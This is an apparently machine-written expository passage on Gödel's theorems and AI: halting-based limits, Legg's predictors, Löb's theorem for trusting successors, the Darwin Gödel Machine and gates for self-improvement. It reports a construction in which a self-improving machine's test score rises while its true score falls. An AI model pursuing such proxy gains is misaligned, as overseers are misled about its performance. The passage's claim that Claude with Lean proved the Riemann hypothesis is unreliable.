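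The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that evaluates whether programs always halt. It assumes that A is deterministic and always finishes running. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that runs A on G itself. If A outputs that G always halts, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops at once.

1. Suppose A answers that G always halts. G then runs forever, so A is wrong.
2. A is accurate, so it never gives this answer.
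3. G therefore always stops.
4. People who trust A can follow these steps, so they can prove that G always halts. A can never report this.

The full proof also covers random systems and systems that sometimes run forever. The program receives a record of A's work and checks whether A could have taken each step, instead of running A itself. This check always finishes, even if A would not.

The first three steps prove only that *if* A is accurate, G always halts. To conclude that G always halts, people rely on their assumption that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan count the resulting solution as provable even if nobody has proved that assumption. Putnam found this gap in the argument from Gödel's theorem. If people trusted an inaccurate system, the same reasoning could convince them that G halts when it actually runs forever.

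Another AI system that assumed A was accurate could solve the instance just as easily, so the advantage isn't specific to humans. Only A can't use the assumption, because if A concluded from it that G always halts, G would run forever and A would be wrong. Whiteley's sentence about Lucas is similar, since everyone except Lucas could consistently assert it.

Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their aim from that of Lucas and Penrose, and say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior overall. They also consider training a new system, A′, to solve the instance that A failed to solve. This works, but A′ then fails on another program, just as each extended formal system has a new Gödel sentence.

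Another version of the theorem shows that incompleteness can limit how quickly A answers a question. For any number of steps T, one can construct a program that does not halt within T steps. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, but A can't determine it until almost T steps have passed. The program runs A to check whether the program itself will halt within T steps, and halts if A outputs no. If A output no early, the program would halt within T steps, and A's answer would be wrong. If T is a billion, an accurate A would have to run for almost a billion steps before answering a question that people could answer at once.

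They prove similar results for planning, for finding routes through huge networks, and for checking whether software ever enters a harmful state. Even a system that only has to give probabilities to within 0.25 must abstain on some program. People who trust the system can prove that this program halts with a probability of at least 99%.

An ordinary language model does not meet the definition of accuracy. If it gives every token some chance of appearing, wrong answers have some chance too, so the theorem does not stop it from reasoning at a human level. Claude combined with a Lean checker comes closer to meeting the definition. If Lean's logic is sound, every statement the checker accepts is true. Mathematicians trust that logic and therefore conclude that it is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the checker can't certify this consistency from Lean's standard axioms alone, but the combination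 still proved the Riemann hypothesis.

### Looser appeals to Gödel

Other writers link Gödel to the tendency of language models to make things up, which researchers call hallucination. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proves that under certain conditions a model's answer must express more confidence than its internal components justify. An overconfident answer can still be right, so the theorems do not show that the answer must be false. The proofs use ideas from economics about combining reports from people with different knowledge, and Karpowicz offers the comparison with Gödel only as speculation.

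Karpowicz also summarises a 2024 paper in which Banerjee and colleagues use the incompleteness theorem to argue that a language model cannot verify its own answers, because its training data is incomplete. As he presents it, this argument confuses two meanings of "incomplete". Training data is incomplete when it leaves out facts, and collecting more data can help, but a formal system is incomplete when its axioms can neither prove nor disprove some statement in its language, which no amount of data changes.

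Xu and colleagues avoid this confusion. They prove that no language model can learn every function a computer can calculate, so each model will give wrong answers for some function. The result is correct, but it doesn't show that the functions people care about are among those a model gets wrong. Suzuki and colleagues found in 2025 that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible.

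*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026), a draft, goes much further. It claims that no sufficiently expressive system with finitely many rules can produce the theorem that it has limits, and it applies this to AI, legal systems and economic models. The argument wrongly assumes that because a machine can list all derivations, it can always decide whether a statement is derivable. The conclusion also conflicts with Gödel's work, since Peano arithmetic proves that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence.

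The Indian Express suggests that incompleteness may limit superintelligence. It answers the objection that language models are not formal systems by saying that they are based on probability and statistics, which are formal systems. That does not make a model's claims theorems of those systems. Weather forecasters also use probability theory, but nobody could derive from its axioms whether it will rain tomorrow. Even a superintelligence that accepted only what Lean can check could prove almost everything that mathematicians have proved, because Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than standard set theory.

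## Incompleteness as an obstacle to self-improvement

If a self-improving machine makes only the changes it can prove to be improvements, incompleteness could limit its progress, because some real improvements may have no proof in its formal system. Gödel's theorems might therefore lower the returns to using intelligence to improve intelligence.

### Powerful predictors that nobody can certify

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a short program could learn to predict almost any pattern. His predictors read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. They have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. A sequence's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, as in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. A "level n"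 predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits.

No predictor can learn every sequence that a computer can generate. For any predictor p, another program can run p and print the opposite of each digit it predicts, so that p is wrong every time. This program is p with a few extra lines, so the sequence it prints is hardly more complex than p. A level-n predictor must therefore have a complexity of at least about n, or it would fail on a sequence it is supposed to learn.

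Level-n predictors exist, and they need only slightly more than n bits. Among all programs of up to n bits, some number h print endless sequences. A predictor with h built in can run all the programs side by side until h of them have printed enough digits, and then copy the first one that agrees with the digits seen so far. It makes only finitely many mistakes. No program can calculate h for every n, but h is a definite number, so the predictor exists.

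Legg then proves that any given formal system F can certify these predictors only up to some level:

1. Write a program that searches through F's proofs for a theorem of the form "p is a level-n predictor", and prints the first such p it finds.
2. The program needs a fixed number of bits for F and the search, plus a few bits to specify n. Suppose the fixed part is 1,000 bits and n is a million, which takes 20 bits to write.
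3. If the search succeeds, a program of about 1,020 bits has printed p, so the complexity of p is at most about 1,020.
4. But a level-million predictor has a complexity of about a million or more. The search must therefore fail, and F has no such theorem.

Legg states the result for any consistent system F, but the argument also requires that F never prove that a program is a level-n predictor when it isn't. Otherwise, the search might return a simple program that is not a level-n predictor, and there would be no contradiction. For reasonable choices of F, Legg estimates that the level beyond which F can't prove that any program is a level-n predictor is on the order of 1,000.

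Legg's theorem rules out only a proof in F of how powerful such predictors are, so he goes too far in concluding that mathematics cannot be used to discover very powerful ones. A machine could find one by guesswork or experiment and use it successfully without that proof. Legg himself expects the development of very general predictors to become mainly experimental. A machine can also add axioms to F, although step 3 implies that certifying level n takes a system that needs roughly n bits to describe.

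The theorem also has little bearing on patterns anyone is likely to meet. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to generate. For the 300th digit, that limit exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a complex predictor. However, the short predictor is too slow to use, so practical predictors can still gain a great deal from extra complexity.

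### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem creates a different problem for machines that rely on proof. It states that if F proves "if A is provable in F, then A", then F proves A. In other words, F can vouch for its own proofs of a statement only if it already proves that statement. The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose F proves "if A is provable in F, then A". Add "not A" to F as an axiom, and call the result F*.
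2. F* proves "not A", so it also proves that A is not provable in F.
3. F* is inconsistent only if F proves A, and F* can prove this connection. F* therefore proves that F* is consistent.
4. By the second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So F* is inconsistent, which means that F proves A.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied this to agents that build similar agents, which build more in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in F that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. If the successor is cleverer, the agent cannot foresee which actions the successor will choose, only that each will be proved safe in F.

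To approve the successor in advance, the agent has to prove, for every action b that the successor might take, "if F proves that b is safe, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, F proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. The agent would therefore have to prove every possible action safe beforehand, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor. If F is consistent and proves that some action is harmful, it cannot prove the required statement for that action.

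The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let F₀ be Peano arithmetic (PA). Let F₁ be F₀ with an extra axiom for each statement A: "if F₀ proves A, then A". Let F₂ extend F₁ in the same way. Two generations of successors then work as follows:

1. The first agent uses F₂ and considers a successor that uses F₁. The successor will take an action only if F₁ proves it safe. According to the axioms of F₂, whatever F₁ proves is true, so the first agent can approve the successor.
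2. The second agent uses F₁. By the same reasoning, it can approve a third agent that uses F₀.
3. The third agent uses F₀, so it cannot approve a fourth agent that also uses F₀.

An agent that starts with a hundred such layers of axioms can approve a hundred successors, one after another, before they run out. Each successor is weaker than its parent only in what it can prove. It could still be faster, know more and be better at finding proofs, so it would not necessarily be less intelligent in practice. But an agent that requires this kind of proof cannot use the same system forever.

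Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. Another approach is to accept less than proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but the paper sketches some first results of that kind for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome.

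Small risks add up over a long line of successors. If each new agent has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that a thousand in a row are all safe is 37%. An agent could reduce the total risk by demanding stronger evidence as the line grows, or by checking successors again after they start work.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead of a permanent guarantee. The paper concludes that constraints of this kind "bound recursive self-improvement (RSI) without precluding its existence". Some improvements don't raise the problem. If an agent can prove that a new program always gives the same answers as its current one, only faster, it can switch without proving that those answers are correct.

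### Proving improvements or testing them

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements, once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected success. It would not make any improvement whose benefit it could not prove. If the rewritten machine also relied on proofs in the same system to change itself, the original would face the additional problem of trusting its successor.

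In practice, self-improvement meets a more ordinary difficulty before incompleteness becomes relevant. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to build a fully self-rewriting solver until capable language model agents appeared. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give an example of why it is so hard to prove that a change is an improvement. Even an extra tool for running tests may confuse a coding agent if the tool was designed for a different setting. Proving that the tool helps would require a precise theory of how the language model will behave, and the lack of such a theory is not a result of Gödel's theorems.

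Their Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead of proving that they help. It starts with a single coding agent, a language model with two simple tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system chooses an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. The chosen agent studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version on coding and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

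After 80 rounds, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. For example, the agents learned to view selected lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. Newer systems have since scored higher, but the comparisons within the experiment are still informative. When the original agent made all the changes, so that improvements did not feed back into the process, the gains tapered off quickly. Gains were also smaller without the archive. The best agent on SWE-bench descended from two versions that had scored worse than their parents.

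The improvements carried over to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. But the system never retrained its language model, and it could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The experiment shows that a machine can improve part of itself without proofs, though 80 rounds with a fixed language model are too few to show how long such gains can continue.

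Later systems relaxed some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can itself be changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which looks at how well an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which develops new tools while working on a problem.

Testing has theoretical limits too. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that if a program (a "gate") must always either accept or reject a proposed update, it cannot accept every real improvement and nothing else. Suppose that a program counts as good if it eventually prints 1, and that the current program prints 0. An update can then run the gate on its own code, print 0 if the gate accepts it and print 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts an update that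 is not an improvement or rejects one that is. Letting the gate make random choices does not help, even if it only has to be right two-thirds of the time.

This rules out a perfect gate, but an imperfect one can still be useful. Suppose the gate accepts an update only if it prints 1 within a million steps, so it never accepts a bad update. The awkward update has to simulate this million-step test before it prints anything, so it runs out of time and the gate rejects it. The update would have printed 1 if it had kept running, so the gate has missed an improvement, but the machine can still make progress with other updates.

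More often, a machine can measure only a rough substitute for its actual goal. Moser and colleagues show that if the tests have a time limit and the list of proposals is finite, a gate can be fully reliable about the score within that limit. They also construct a series of updates in which this limited score rises every time while the true score falls. A machine that relies on tests can therefore get worse while appearing to improve, which is a more practical worry than missing a few improvements it cannot prove.

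### Can arithmetic verify its own consistency?

In his survey *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that logicians have drawn too strong a conclusion from Gödel's second theorem. He accepts that Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove Con(PA), the sentence that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. But he thinks this sentence is stronger than what David Hilbert originally meant by consistency.

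His reason is that PA's axioms cannot single out the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms also hold in structures that contain infinitely large "numbers" as well. In some of these structures, Con(PA) is false because an infinitely large number meets PA's definition of a code of a proof of 0 = 1. Such a number doesn't encode an actual proof, because actual proofs are finite. Artemov therefore represents consistency by an infinite series of statements: 0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, 1 is not the code of such a proof, and so on.

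If PA is consistent, it proves each statement in the series by simple checking. Artemov adds a *selector proof*, which has two parts. The first is a procedure that takes any number n and constructs a proof in PA of the statement about n. The second is a single proof in PA that the procedure always succeeds. The procedure works like this:

1. Given a proof in PA, find a limit on how complex its statements are.
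2. PA cannot define truth for all statements of arithmetic, but it can define truth for statements up to any fixed level of complexity. Choose a definition that covers every line of the proof.
3. Show that the axioms used are true under this definition and that each rule leads from truths to truths, so every line is true.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it cannot be the last line.

PA can thus prove "for every x, PA proves that x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". To derive Con(PA) from this, PA would also have to prove that whatever it proves about each x is true. Löb's theorem rules this out, so Artemov's result does not contradict Gödel's. He notes that the second theorem still rules out selector proofs that use only a fixed, finite set of PA's axioms. PA also has no selector proof that PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom is consistent.

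Artemov discusses the objection that an inconsistent system could also prove its own consistency. He replies that the evidence for consistency comes from the ordinary mathematical argument, and that writing it out in PA shows only that it uses no outside assumptions. This is a fair answer, but the argument relies on PA's axioms, so it will not reassure anyone who doubts them.

A second objection is that selector proofs can be trivial. For example, a procedure could check whether n is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. If n isn't, the procedure writes out the check as a proof of that fact. If n is, the procedure uses the contradiction to prove that n isn't. PA can also prove that this procedure always succeeds, but this gives no reason to believe that PA is consistent. Artemov excludes the procedure by requiring a meaningful mathematical argument behind it. He points out that Gödel's theorem needs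 a similar judgement to exclude Rosser's version of consistency, which PA can easily prove.

That comparison is reasonable, but it leaves the main disagreement open. Someone who thinks consistency is a single claim about all proofs will not accept a method for proving each case separately as a proof of that claim, even with a guarantee that the method never fails. Artemov replies that no sentence of PA expresses the original claim exactly. The mathematics does not settle which representation should be called "consistency".

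He also argues that his result undermines Lucas's and Penrose's arguments and removes a perceived barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. The result does weaken the claim that a machine can establish nothing useful about its own consistency. But selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, so PA still cannot prove its Gödel sentence.

They do not solve the problem of trusting a successor either. If the successor presents a proof that an action is safe, its parent can check the proof and accept the conclusion. To approve the successor in advance, however, the parent must trust proofs that nobody has seen yet, and Löb's theorem still prevents F from justifying that trust. The parent could avoid this problem by checking every action as it comes, if it can keep up with a faster successor.

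### Limits on proof, not on the pace of improvement

In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) considers a series of AI systems, each of which can solve every task that the previous one could. He defines a system's capability as the probability that it can solve a task drawn at random from a fixed range, and proves that the gain in capability from one system to the next must eventually shrink towards zero. He also argues that if the systems reason within a sufficiently strong formal theory, some logical tasks will always remain unsolved.

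The gains shrink because the scale stops at 100%, as it does for exam scores, and not because of logic. They would shrink even if every task were solvable. The proof also doesn't show when the gains will shrink, since capability could stay at 20% for a thousand systems and then jump to 90%. The unsolvable logical tasks might also be so rare that they make no noticeable difference to the total.

Legg's and Löb's theorems limit what a machine can prove in advance about a predictor or a successor, whereas the software returns, r, depend on how much research effort the next improvement takes. The theorems therefore don't give a rate at which improvement slows either. Whether r is above or below 1, a machine might stop early if it requires proof, or continue for a long time if it relies on tests.
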